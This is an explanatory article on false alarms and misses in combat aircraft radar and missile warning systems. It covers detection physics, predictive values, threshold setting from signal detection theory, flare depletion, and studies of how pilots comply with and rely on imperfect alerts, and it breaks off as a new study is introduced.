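# False alarms, misses and pilots' reliance on automated threat warnings in combat aircraft

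## How aircraft detect radars and missiles, and how a warning can be wrong

Combat aircraft carry automatic systems that warn the crew when a hostile radar is tracking them or a missile is approaching. The radar warning receiver (RWR) passively detects radar signals, identifies their source and warns the crew. The missile warning system (MWS) uses sensors, usually ultraviolet or infrared, to detect an approaching missile, and can trigger countermeasures such as flares. Both systems produce false alarms (alerts for threats that are not there) and misses (real threats that trigger no alert). These errors can lead to aircraft losses. *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010) reports that, in a simulator study with US Air Force F-16 pilots, more missiles hit the aircraft as the warning sensor's false alarm rate rose.

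An aircraft needs both systems because missiles find their targets in different ways. Many depend on a radar, whose transmissions the target can detect. A heat-seeking missile transmits nothing and homes in on infrared radiation from the aircraft's engines and skin. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, a US Navy introduction to the subject, notes that the flash of the launch may be the first sign of danger, with a few seconds left to respond.

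### From radar pulse to cockpit symbol

A surface-to-air missile battery's radar sends out short pulses and waits for their echoes. The aircraft's radar warning receiver (RWR) needs only the outgoing pulse, which weakens with the square of the distance. The radar needs the echo, which weakens with the fourth power of the distance because the signal has to travel both ways. *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, explains that the aircraft can therefore detect the radar well before the radar detects the aircraft.

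The pulse reaches small antennas on the airframe, typically one for each quadrant, which immediately give the system a rough bearing. The receiver behind them has to cover tens of gigahertz because nobody knows in which band the next threat will transmit, whereas a tracking radar's own receiver covers a few megahertz. Noise increases in proportion to bandwidth, and the RWR can detect the pulse despite this only because a radar's main beam arrives so strong.

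The receiver records each pulse's frequency, width, power, direction and time of arrival. When a second pulse arrives from the same radar, the receiver can also measure the pulse repetition interval, the time between successive pulses, which the U.S. Air Force Academy considers the most diagnostic number an RWR measures. Other properties take longer to measure, such as the time between sweeps of a search radar's beam, which takes at least six seconds to measure if the beam sweeps past every six seconds.

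Pulses from every radar in view arrive mixed together, thousands a second. The RWR's processor groups pulses that share a frequency, direction and width, and works out the repetition interval within each group. It then looks for a match in the threat library, a stored set of signal descriptions that crews and engineers also call mission data. Intelligence organisations build the library by recording radars in advance. A radar that nobody has recorded has no entry, and a wrong or ambiguous entry can put the wrong name on the scope.

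The processor also estimates what the radar is doing. An engagement usually runs from search to track to launch. While the radar searches, its beam passes over the aircraft at intervals. When it begins to track, the beam stays on the aircraft and the pulses come faster. In one of the Academy's exercises, a 10 GHz radar goes from 1,000 pulses a second to 10,000 while the bearing holds steady and the power rises. If the battery then fires, the radar may change its signal again to guide the missile, and the RWR responds with a more insistent tone and, on many displays, a flashing symbol. The RWR gives this warning because the radar is transmitting as radars do when they guide a missile; it has not detected the missile itself.

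The warnings a crew receives vary with the age of the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a range from the warning light and audio tone of Vietnam-era fighters to computer-controlled screens with letters and numbers. A typical modern scope shows the crew's own aircraft at the centre and each radar as a symbol at its bearing. Some systems can also respond to threats. The F-15's new suite gives the crew the identity and location of possible threats and can respond with jamming or expendables, according to *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning and Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

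### From rocket plume to flares

If a soldier fires a shoulder-launched, heat-seeking missile from three kilometres away, the RWR can't detect it because it emits no radar signal. But the rocket motor's flame radiates from the ultraviolet well into the infrared, and sensors on the airframe detect it as a new bright point.

The processor then has to decide whether the point is a missile, and it does so by following it for a moment. White lists what sets a missile apart. It is small, where most natural backgrounds are large. On an intercept course it keeps a nearly constant bearing from the aircraft while the ground behind it slides past. And it brightens fast, because the irradiance *E* at the sensor (the power falling on each unit of area) depends on the source's intensity *I* and its range *R*:

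E = I / R²

Irradiance quadruples when the range halves, so a brightening point suggests an approaching missile and also lets the system roughly estimate the time to impact. If the motor burns steadily and the closing speed is constant, that time equals twice the irradiance divided by its rate of increase. For example, a point brightening by 50% a second would be four seconds from impact. The result is an estimate because real motors burn less evenly and the air absorbs some of the radiation.

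Once the track looks enough like a missile, the system declares a threat. On the Navy-designed system that the US Army fitted to its Apache helicopters, the processor notifies the crew and simultaneously points a laser at the missile to jam its seeker, according to DOT&E's *Army Integration of the Department of the Navy (DON) Large Aircraft Infrared*. Other aircraft eject flares, which attract the seeker more strongly than the aircraft's own heat. Most infrared missiles cannot search for a target again in flight, so one that has followed a flare far enough cannot return to the aircraft.

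The system has very little time to do all of this. A shoulder-launched missile takes a little over eleven seconds to cover five kilometres, about seven to cover three and about three to cover one. White reports that observers in Iraq recorded shots from distances ranging from less than one kilometre to two. At that range the system has roughly a second to decide whether a missile is approaching, and a crew that had to weigh the alert and then press a button would often be too late. Waiting for more evidence would make the decision more certain but leave less time to respond.

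The choice of sensor also affects the errors. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all sunlight in one part of the ultraviolet, so almost any source detected in that band at lower altitudes is man-made. However, air scatters ultraviolet, which keeps the useful range short. White also judges such sensors impractical on aircraft with afterburners because the jet's own exhaust radiates in the same band, a serious drawback for fighters. Infrared carries farther and may allow the system to follow the missile's hot body after its motor has burned out, but infrared sensors also detect other warm objects. *Two-color infrared missile warning sensors*, a paper on choosing wavelengths, reported that this complex background caused a false-alarm rate that had until then kept infrared sensors out of missile warning. It proposed comparing two infrared bands in which a missile's plume and the background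 differ. The Apache's system uses two-colour sensors.

### The four outcomes

Any detector that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The system gives an alert | The system gives no alert |
|---|---|---|
| A threat is present | Hit: a missile battery's radar locks on, and the RWR shows the right symbol at the right bearing. | Miss: a missile fired from close range arrives before the MWS has declared it. |
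| No threat is present | False alarm: over a city the MWS takes an industrial flame for a rocket motor and ejects flares. | Correct rejection: the MWS registers a burning vehicle, and neither a tone nor a flare follows. |

For threat warnings, a "hit" is a correct alert, whether or not the missile strikes the aircraft.

Correct rejections far outnumber all other outcomes, and crews hardly notice them because nothing happens. An RWR cannot detect a heat-seeking missile, so an engineer testing the receiver would not count its silence as a miss, but for the pilot the missile is a real threat that came without an alert. The U.S. Air Force Academy lists other cases in which an RWR gives no warning: radars that spread their energy too thinly to detect, radars that stay off until the last moment, and weapons that fly their final seconds without transmitting. Anyone who quotes a miss rate should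 say whether it covers only the threats the system was built to detect or all the threats the crew may meet.

### What crews call a false alarm

Pilots use "false alarm" for several different events, so a squadron's complaint about its warning system is hard to act on until someone works out which of these events occurred.

Sometimes nothing was there. Noise in a sensor crossed the threshold, or the processor grouped stray pulses into a radar that does not exist.

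Sometimes the system detects a real source but misidentifies it. If a friendly fighter's radar resembles an entry in the threat library, the scope can show a hostile missile battery. This is also a false alarm in the strict sense, because the announced threat is absent. When the system mistakes one hostile radar for another, it produces both a false alarm for the absent weapon and a miss for the one that is present, and the crew may defend against the wrong missile. A test that checks only whether the system alerted would score this as a success.

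A nuisance alert is one that is technically correct but requires no action. For example, the MWS may detect a missile fired at another aircraft in the formation. The crew has nothing to defend against but could still use the alert to warn the aircraft under attack, so the label fits only if "action" means defending their own aircraft.

A pilot might report four false alarms from one sortie. If one came from noise, two from a friendly radar and one from a missile fired at a wingman, the strict count is three false alarms and one nuisance alert. The causes also need different fixes. A higher threshold may deal with the noise, and a corrected library entry may deal with the friendly radar. To avoid the nuisance alert, the system has to estimate where a missile is going as well as detect it. Bearing helps because a missile heading for another aircraft drifts across the view, though the drift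 may be too small to detect in the first moments of flight.

### Terms for the detector and for the crew

An MWS might score every bright source from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a missile, and raise an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. Most missiles would score high and most fires low, but the two groups would overlap. With a threshold of 80, few fires would trigger an alert, but the system would miss some missiles. At 40, it would catch nearly every missile but also react to many fires. Lowering the threshold always reduces misses and increases false alarms.

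Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is how well a detector separates threats from everything else, regardless of where its threshold is set. In the example, it is the difference between the average scores of the missiles and the fires, divided by the spread of the scores. At a d′ of zero, the scores do not help distinguish missiles from fires. Moving the threshold is easy, but it reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, which White hopes to get by combining wavelength, size, motion and brightening over time, since none of these is adequate alone. He does not expect anyone to completely solve the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

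An alert's reliability also depends on the base rate, which is how often real threats occur per flight hour or per event examined. Sensitivity, threshold and base rate together determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent periods or events in which there is no threat.

A system's error profile describes which errors it makes, how often, and in what conditions. One MWS might produce most of its false alarms over cities and most of its misses at very short range. Researchers call a system false-alarm-prone if its errors are mostly false alarms and miss-prone if they are mostly misses.

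Two more terms, compliance and reliance, describe how the crew responds to the warning system. Compliance is acting on an alert as though the threat were real, for example by breaking into a turn when the tone sounds. Reliance is taking silence to mean safety, and so attending to other tasks, such as the pilot's own radar or the bombing run. A pilot can be high in one and low in the other. Someone who turns at every alert but still searches the ground for smoke trails when the system is silent has high compliance and low reliance. The reverse is a pilot who responds little to alerts but never looks outside without one. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance, in which pilots who have experienced false alerts respond to later ones more slowly, less often or not at all.

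### Why the pilot may never learn whether an alert was true

People usually learn how far to trust an alarm by checking what set it off, as when a smoke alarm sounds and they find either a fire or burnt toast. Pilots have little chance to check a missile alert this way. A missile that covers three kilometres in seven seconds is small and fast, and may be coming from behind or below. A pilot who spends two of those seconds looking for it loses more than a quarter of the time available for defence. A search radar is easier to check because it may stay on the RWR scope for minutes, long enough for the pilot to compare its position with the briefed map or ask a wingman. Most of that time is lost once the indication changes to launch.

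Even after the event, the crew often cannot tell whether a missile warning was correct. If the aircraft releases flares, turns and is not hit, the missile may have followed a flare, it may have been going to miss anyway, or there may have been no missile. These cases can look identical from the cockpit, and the better the countermeasures work, the more often a true alert ends the same way as a false one. Radar warnings leave a similar doubt. In the U.S. Air Force Academy's exercise, the 10 GHz radar that had been tracking the aircraft suddenly disappears from the scope. The operators may have switched it off, or the weapon may have changed to a silent form of guidance, so the Academy advises treating the disappearance as a possible engagement.

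Misses are even harder to learn from, because if the system gives no warning and the missile flies wide, the pilot may never know that anyone fired. A pilot's own count of the system's errors will therefore include many alerts that may or may not have been false and very few misses, whatever the real proportions.

Recordings help somewhat in checking whether a warning was right. BAE Systems' *AN/AAR-57 Common Missile Warning System (CMWS)*, the maker's description of the US Army's standard missile warning equipment, lists data recording for analysis after the mission. An analyst can review what the sensors registered and may recognise a flare stack or a real missile plume. But the recording comes from the same sensors that produced the alert, and the pilot gets any answer only after landing.

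Test flights can also leave a crew very familiar with a system's false alarms without their ever having heard it warn of a real missile. White says that testers fire a limited number of real missiles at a cable car or a raised platform, but launch none when they fly the installed system with a crew aboard.

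## Working out how often a warning will be true, and setting the threshold

Crews can seldom confirm whether a missile alert was true, so they learn little from experience about how often alerts are true. Calculation gives a better estimate, using the share of threats that the system detects, the frequency of its false alarms, and the base rate, which is how often a threat is actually present. A manufacturer can measure the first two on a test range. The base rate depends on where the aircraft flies and who is on the ground beneath it, so nobody can determine it by testing the equipment.

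### From detection rates to predictive values

Suppose an MWS examines a series of events, each a bright point that might be a missile. Call the base rate *p*, here the share of events that are real threats. The hit rate *H* is the share of threats that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless events that trigger one. True alerts then make up *pH* of all events, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*)*F*. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the PPV:

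PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The NPV is the equivalent for silence, the harmless events without an alert divided by all events without one:

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

When threats are rare, almost all the events the system examines are harmless, so *F* applies to far more events than *H* does. Suppose a detector catches 99% of threats (*H* = 0.99) and reacts wrongly to 0.5% of harmless events (*F* = 0.005), and one event in 1,000 is a threat. In 100,000 events, the 100 threats produce 99 alerts and the 99,900 harmless events produce about 500, so only about one alert in six is true. A pilot who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" will probably expect a much higher proportion, but the 99% is the share of threats that trigger an alert, and the pilot needs to know how likely an alert is to be true.

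In flight nobody counts the harmless events, so it is often more practical to count false alarms per flight hour. With *t* threats and *f* false alarms per hour, the formula keeps its shape:

PPV = Ht / (Ht + f)

In this invented example, an MWS detects 95% of launches and gives one false alarm per 10 flight hours. The table shows its results over 2,000 flight hours in a quiet theatre, a moderately dangerous one and a very dangerous one.

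| Launches at the aircraft | True alerts in 2,000 hours | False alarms in 2,000 hours | PPV | Missed launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 2,000 hours | 0.95 | 200 | about 0.5% | one per 40,000 hours |
| One per 100 hours | 19 | 200 | about 9% | one per 2,000 hours |
| One per 5 hours | 380 | 200 | about 66% | one per 100 hours |

The equipment is identical in all three rows. In the quiet theatre a crew hears about 210 false alarms for each true alert, while in the very dangerous one about two alerts in three are true. A squadron that moves from one to the other brings habits suited to the theatre it left. The same mismatch can arise within a sortie, when an aircraft takes off from a safe base, crosses a front line and comes back, and the warning tone sounds the same throughout.

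As the threat rises, alerts become more believable but silence becomes less reliable. Misses are 400 times as frequent in the very dangerous theatre as in the quiet one. A fleet flying 1,000 hours a month would have ten undetected launches a month in the very dangerous theatre, compared with one in more than three years in the quiet one. The NPV makes this difference look small, because an hour of silence is free of missed launches about 99.998% of the time in the quiet theatre and about 99% of the time in the very dangerous one. The NPV also depends on the length of the silence, and rises to 99.9% for a six-minute period in the very dangerous theatre. Missed launches per hour is the more useful figure for flight planning.

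A better detection rate would barely raise the PPV in the quiet theatre. If the MWS caught every launch, crews there would get one more true alert per 40,000 hours, and the PPV would still be about 0.5%. To make half the alerts true, the manufacturer would have to cut false alarms from one per 10 hours to one per 2,100 hours.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had built systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but crashes are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would precede one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the more general point that a detector of dangerous conditions often has a low PPV even when it is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict. A low PPV is therefore poor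 evidence of a bad detector, since it may only reflect how rare the danger is.

### Where to put the threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s, gives a rule for choosing the threshold. It starts from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a threat is present than if none is. For example, a missile might be 50 times more likely than a fire to appear as a brightening point on a steady bearing. The odds of a threat after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

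An alert is worth giving when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of alerting, that is, when

(probability of a threat) × (cost of a miss) > (probability of no threat) × (cost of a false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the lowest likelihood ratio that justifies an alert, which the theory calls β*:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The first bracket raises the threshold when threats are rare, and the second lowers it when a miss is very harmful. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a fuller form of the rule, with a value for each of the four outcomes. This form weights a false alarm by how much worse it is than a correct rejection, and a miss by how much worse it is than a hit.

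Here is the rule at work, again with invented numbers. Threats make up 1% of events, a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and the detector has a sensitivity (d′) of 3. Then

β* = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 500) = 0.198

The system should alert even on evidence that is five times likelier to come from something harmless. To turn this into a threshold, assume that the scores of harmless events and of threats each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages lie 3 apart. Measured upwards from the average harmless score, the best threshold is

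d′/2 + (ln β*)/d′ = 1.5 − 0.54 = 0.96

About 98% of threats score above 0.96, and so do about 17% of harmless events. Because harmless events outnumber threats by 99 to 1, the PPV is about 5.5%, or roughly 17 false alerts for each true one. The next table compares this threshold with two stricter ones over 10,000 events, 100 of them threats. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Threats detected | False alarms | PPV | Total cost |
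|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, the lowest-cost setting | 98 | about 1,670 | 5.5% | about 2,700 |
| 1.50, midway between the averages | 93 | about 660 | 12% | about 4,000 |
| 2.45, where half the alerts are true | 71 | about 70 | 50% | about 14,600 |

If a commander required half the alerts to be true, the system would give no warning of 29 in every 100 missiles. Counting a missed missile as 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm would be more than five times that at the best threshold, which gives 17 false alerts for each true one. At the best threshold, the weakest event that triggers an alert has about one chance in 500 of being a missile, so ignoring it would do about as much expected harm as a false alarm. Raising or lowering the threshold would therefore increase the total harm.

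Only a better detector improves the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the PPV at the same time. If engineers raised d′ from 3 to 4.5 and reset the threshold by the same rule, the system would detect 99.5% of threats and give false alarms for 3% of harmless events. The PPV would rise to about 25%, so about three in four alerts would still be false.

The rule also implies that no single threshold suits every theatre. Suppose the MWS of the first example meets 50 harmless bright sources an hour. Its 95% hit rate and one false alarm per 10 hours at the factory setting then correspond to a d′ of about 4.5. If a miss again counts as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting in the quiet theatre is much stricter, detecting only 86% of launches and giving one false alarm per 65 hours. In the very dangerous theatre, the best setting detects 99% of launches and gives nearly one false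 alarm an hour. The combined harm from misses and false alarms is more than twice as high at the factory setting as at the best setting in the quiet theatre, and about three times as high in the dangerous one. A crew in the dangerous theatre would probably mistake the better setting for a fault, because alerts would sound nearly four times as often and almost all the extra ones would be false.

### What each error costs

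The best threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a judgement about war rather than a property of the sensor. If a miss were only 50 times as bad, the detector with a d′ of 3 would, at its best threshold, catch 90% of threats and react to 4% of harmless events. If a miss were 5,000 times as bad, it would catch 99.7% of threats and react to 42% of harmless events. A tenfold error in the base rate moves the threshold about as far as a tenfold change in this ratio.

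Wasted flares are the easiest consequence of a false alarm to count. According to *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, an aircraft typically carries two to ten dispensers, each holding 15 to 30 cartridges. Every alert that triggers a release uses up a salvo, whether or not there is a missile, and an aircraft that has emptied its dispensers has no flares left for the next missile.

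Hovland built a mathematical model of this drain. Missile attacks and false alarms arrive at random, each at its own average rate, and both draw on the same stock. The model then adds up the chance of surviving the mission over every possible sequence of attacks and false alarms. For a single attack while flares remain, the chance of survival is

S = s₀ + D(1 − s₀)e

where *s₀* is the chance of surviving with no flares at all (some missiles simply don't work), *D* is the chance that the MWS detects the missile, and *e* is the chance that the flares decoy a missile that does work.

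The formula helps to estimate the harm done by a miss. Suppose, using invented values, that an aircraft survives 30% of attacks without flares and that flares decoy 80% of working missiles. The chance of survival is then 86% if the MWS detects the missile and 30% if it doesn't. A miss therefore lowers the chance of survival by 56 percentage points, rather than 100, because the missile might have failed anyway and the flares might not have worked. Where an alert would come too late for any response to help, a miss does no extra harm, so there is no benefit in lowering the threshold to catch such shots.

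It also shows that the harm done by a false alarm varies. Suppose an aircraft carries 60 flares on a two-hour sortie and averages one false alarm an hour. The chance that false alarms alone empty the dispensers is about 1 in 20,000 if each alert releases six flares, and about 1 in 19 if each releases twelve. At five false alarms an hour and six flares per alert, the chance is more than half. A false alarm early in the sortie, when the dispensers are full, does little harm, but one that uses the last salvo may do almost as much harm as a miss. Hovland therefore proposes adjusting the warning system's main parameters during the mission, which ideally would protect the aircraft significantly better than fixed settings.

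In Hovland's model, the only harm a false alarm does is to use up flares. But it can also prompt a hard defensive turn, which loses height and speed, breaks up the formation and may carry the aircraft towards defences the crew had planned to avoid. If the pilot jettisons bombs and external fuel tanks to turn harder, the sortie is probably over. If the crew abandons an attack because of a false alarm, another crew may have to fly through the same defences the next day and be exposed to real missiles.

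A miss can lead to the loss of the aircraft and the people in it, put rescue crews at risk, and leave the target standing. If a false alarm wastes only a few flares, the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm might be many thousands to one. If the false alarm makes the crew abandon an attack that another crew must repeat, the ratio could be well under a hundred to one. Anyone who proposes a threshold should say which response to an alert they have assumed.

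### The habit of setting thresholds low

Designers in most safety-critical industries don't work out how often a warning will be true before setting the threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe what they call the fail-safe approach. The designer sets the threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so the system gives an alarm at the slightest deviation from normal. As a result, most of its alarms are false.

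The habit is understandable. A missed missile may bring down an aircraft and start an investigation into why the system gave no warning. Each false alarm does little harm by itself, and the harm falls on crews rather than on the manufacturer. The worked example also gives the habit some support, since a very low PPV can be the right result when a miss is 500 times as harmful as a false alarm.

But the fail-safe approach sets the threshold from the cost ratio alone and ignores the base rate. When threats are rare enough, the base rate outweighs even a large cost ratio and the best threshold is strict, as in the quiet theatre above. In a review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley observe that operators commonly neglect automation because of its false alarms, and that this often happens because nobody considered the base rate when trading false alarms against misses.

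Another weakness, which the cost table above shares, is the assumption that somebody acts on every alert. That is roughly true when the MWS ejects flares automatically, but much less certain when a pilot has to respond. In Cafarelli and Hansman's simulator study, F-16 pilots reacted more slowly as false alarms became more frequent.

### Why the best threshold changes when a pilot is involved

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. In their model, an automatic monitor watches a process and alerts a person, who may then look at the data, confirm or reject the alert, and act. Both work from noisy information that partly overlaps. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold for the best balance of hits and false alarms from the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this does not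 give the best combined performance of monitor and person, and that designers could improve that performance greatly by taking the operator's workload into account.

A change to the cost table shows how this can happen. Suppose, using invented percentages, that pilots act on 60% of alerts when one in 18 is true, 80% when one in eight is true, and all of them when half are true. A real missile now does its damage if the MWS misses it or the pilot ignores the alert. The lowest threshold, which was the best of the three for the machine alone, becomes the worst, as its total cost rises from 2,700 to about 21,600. The middle threshold costs about 13,200, and the strict one still costs 14,600.

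The best threshold can be lower when the pilot checks alerts. If the pilot examines every alert, confirming 90% of the true ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones, a false alert does only a tenth as much damage as before. The machine should then alert more readily, on about 41% of harmless events instead of 17%. But this gives the pilot more than 4,000 alerts to check over the 10,000 events, compared with fewer than 1,800 at the old threshold. A pilot could conceivably check alerts this way for a search radar, but not for a missile seven seconds away. Whether a designer should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on what the pilot has time to do, and Sorkin and Woods's result does not justify raising it in every case.

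*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* interprets their analysis as favouring stricter settings, because person and machine together may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. It adds that this is harder to achieve when hazards are rare, because insisting on few misses then produces many more false alarms.

### How much a pilot and a warning can add to each other

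In the last example, the pilot's checking makes the result worse. Even at the best threshold, the warning system and pilot together produce a loss of about 5,500, compared with 2,700 if the pilot acts on every alert. The pilot rejects one true alert in ten, and because a miss counts 500 times as much as a false alert, this outweighs the benefit of all the false alerts avoided. A pilot with the same eyesight could do much better by requiring less evidence after an alert than at other times.

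Signal detection theory gives the size of this adjustment. Meyer and Kuchar, and Douer and Meyer (2019) in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, replace the base rate in the formula for β* with the probability of a threat given whether the system has alerted. That probability is the PPV after an alert and one minus the NPV after silence. For the detector with a d′ of 3 at its lowest-cost setting, β* falls from 0.198 to 0.034 after an alert and rises to about 8 after silence. The pilot should therefore respond to an alert unless independent evidence counts against a missile by more than about 29 to 1, and should respond without an alert only if that evidence favours a missile by at least about 8 to 1.

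Seeing no missile is much weaker evidence than the 29 to 1 needed to justify not defending. If a pilot who looks out would spot a real missile 30% of the time, and would imagine one 1% of the time when none was there, then seeing nothing is only 1.4 times likelier when there is no missile than when there is one. The pilot should still defend, even though about 96% of alerts are false when the pilot looks and sees nothing, and this may be the hardest result for pilots to accept.

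Meyer and Kuchar also worked out the most that a yes-or-no warning can add to a person's own detection. They gave the person and the aid different sensitivities, let the person shift thresholds perfectly after each alert or silence, and varied the aid's threshold until the pair performed best. If the aid passed on its full evidence instead of a bare yes or no, the combined sensitivity could reach the square root of the sum of the squares. A yes-or-no signal loses some of that, and the results fit this approximation closely:

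combined d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₚ d′ₐ)

where d′ₚ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ the aid's.

The gains are small, and they are largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, together they reach about 1.3. With an aid whose d′ is 0.5, the same person reaches only about 1.08. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06.

A pilot has almost no way of detecting a missile that approaches from behind and below without the MWS, so the pilot's own d′ is close to zero, and the pilot and the MWS together do about as well as the MWS alone. Even a pilot with a d′ of 1 would raise the combined d′ only to about 3.02 if the MWS had a d′ of 3. With a radar warning, the pilot may have a good deal of information that the receiver lacks, such as the briefed positions of missile batteries and the positions of friendly fighters. The pilot's d′ may then be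 closer to the receiver's, so the pilot's judgement adds more.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the person gives the warning exactly the weight it deserves. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated that a person who trusts a poor aid too much can detect less than with no aid, and that someone who trusts an excellent aid too little does worse than the aid would alone. When the person and the aid are about equally good, trusting the aid too much or too little does little harm, but when one is far better, a small error in trust can cancel the whole benefit.

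In experiments, people mostly err by adjusting their threshold too little, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had students search blurred images for a target digit after seeing a red or green cue. With the better cues, the students averaged a d′ of 2.39 in their last block, but they would have scored 3.03 by ignoring the images and copying the cue. The students were not pilots, the targets appeared in half the images, and the students were in no danger, so the size of the loss may be different in a cockpit.

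Douer and Meyer measure how much a person aided by an automated system contributes to a decision. Their measure is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the system's output is known, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. It is zero for a pilot who always does what the warning indicates, and one for a pilot whose actions are unrelated to the warning. When the system is far better than the person, the person's contribution must be close to zero to get the best results, and Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes anything meaningful. For missile alerts, this favours an automatic response for accuracy as well as speed, provided that the system detects missiles better than the pilot does.

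The models leave out workload, which may be the main reason for fitting a warning system at all. Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid of modest sensitivity can be worthwhile if it saves effort. A pilot who doesn't have to scan the ground for smoke trails, for example, can concentrate on the attack. The models also assume that the person and the aid make mistakes independently, which is often untrue. A pilot who looks where the MWS points and sees a flame may be looking at the refinery that set off the alert, and would then confidently confirm a false alarm.

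## Predicting what false alarms and misses do to an operator's behaviour

A pilot who hears a missile alert needs to know how often alerts are true (the PPV), while a pilot who hears none needs to know how often silence is safe (the NPV). Neither needs the other number. Meyer (2004) built a theory of behaviour on this difference in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. It predicts that compliance rises and falls with the PPV and reliance with the NPV, so a change in one number should not affect the other response.

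*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) describes the earlier experiment that led to the idea. Meyer gave students a detection task in a simulated production plant and varied the quality of the warning indicator between groups. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. People therefore do not always respond to warnings as the theory prescribes.

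### What the theory predicts in a cockpit

Suppose one pilot has an MWS that often gives false alarms but almost never misses a missile. According to the theory, this pilot will hesitate at the tone, perhaps looking outside first, and will concentrate fully on the radar or the bombing run whenever the system is quiet. Another pilot has an MWS that often misses missiles but almost never gives a false alarm. The theory predicts that this pilot will turn as soon as the tone sounds, but when the system is quiet will keep breaking off to search the ground for smoke trails, and will do the bombing run less well as a result.

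Researchers can measure compliance directly by recording how often and how fast people respond to an alert. Reliance is harder to observe because people who rely on a warning system do nothing when it is silent. Researchers therefore measure how well people do a second task while the system is silent, or they record where people look.

The predictive values depend on where the crew is flying, so crews who move from a quiet theatre to a dangerous one should begin to respond faster to alerts and look outside more, even if their equipment has not changed.

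A low positive predictive value does not necessarily make people ignore alerts, because how serious each error is also matters. Meyer groups the influences on a person's response into normative factors (which determine the best response), features of the task and features of the operator. Positive and negative predictive value belong to the first group, so the theory predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size.

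### Where student pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to observe both responses. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported on them. They also searched the ground for small camouflaged targets on the way and watched a set of gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting up to 30 seconds.

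One group of pilots had no aid, and another had an audible alert that was always right. A third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
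| Time looking at the search window, quiet periods | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Time to report a failure, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures reported, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay before the first look starts at the alert or, for pilots with no aid, at the failure itself. The unaided pilots' first look came later, on average, than their report, so the two averages presumably cover different failures.

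The miss-prone group behaved as the theory predicts. When an alert sounded, these pilots looked at the gauges as quickly as those with a perfect aid. When no alert sounded, they looked at the gauges more than three times as much as the perfect-aid group, which left less time for the search. They even watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid did, yet they reported fewer failures in busy periods.

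Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms complied less with its alerts, as expected. They first looked at the gauges 11.5 seconds later than pilots with a perfect aid, and reported failures 18.5 seconds later. About seven seconds of the delay therefore came after they had looked, and Wickens and colleagues conclude that the pilots spent it checking that the alert was true. A missile fired from three kilometres away would arrive in that time. This comparison is rough because the failures lasted 30 seconds and came while the pilots were inspecting a target, which gave them good reason to finish the inspection first.

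One result did not fit the theory. In quiet periods, the false-alarm-prone group spent twice as much time looking at the gauges as the group with a perfect aid, and almost as much as the group with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the whole system. But the aid had also missed a failure, so the pilots had some reason to watch the gauges. Each pilot encountered four errors, which is very few to learn from.

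### Two aids with mirrored errors

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory with many more errors per person. It appeared first as a University of Illinois technical report and then in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007. Later researchers often cite it as evidence that false alarms do more damage than misses.

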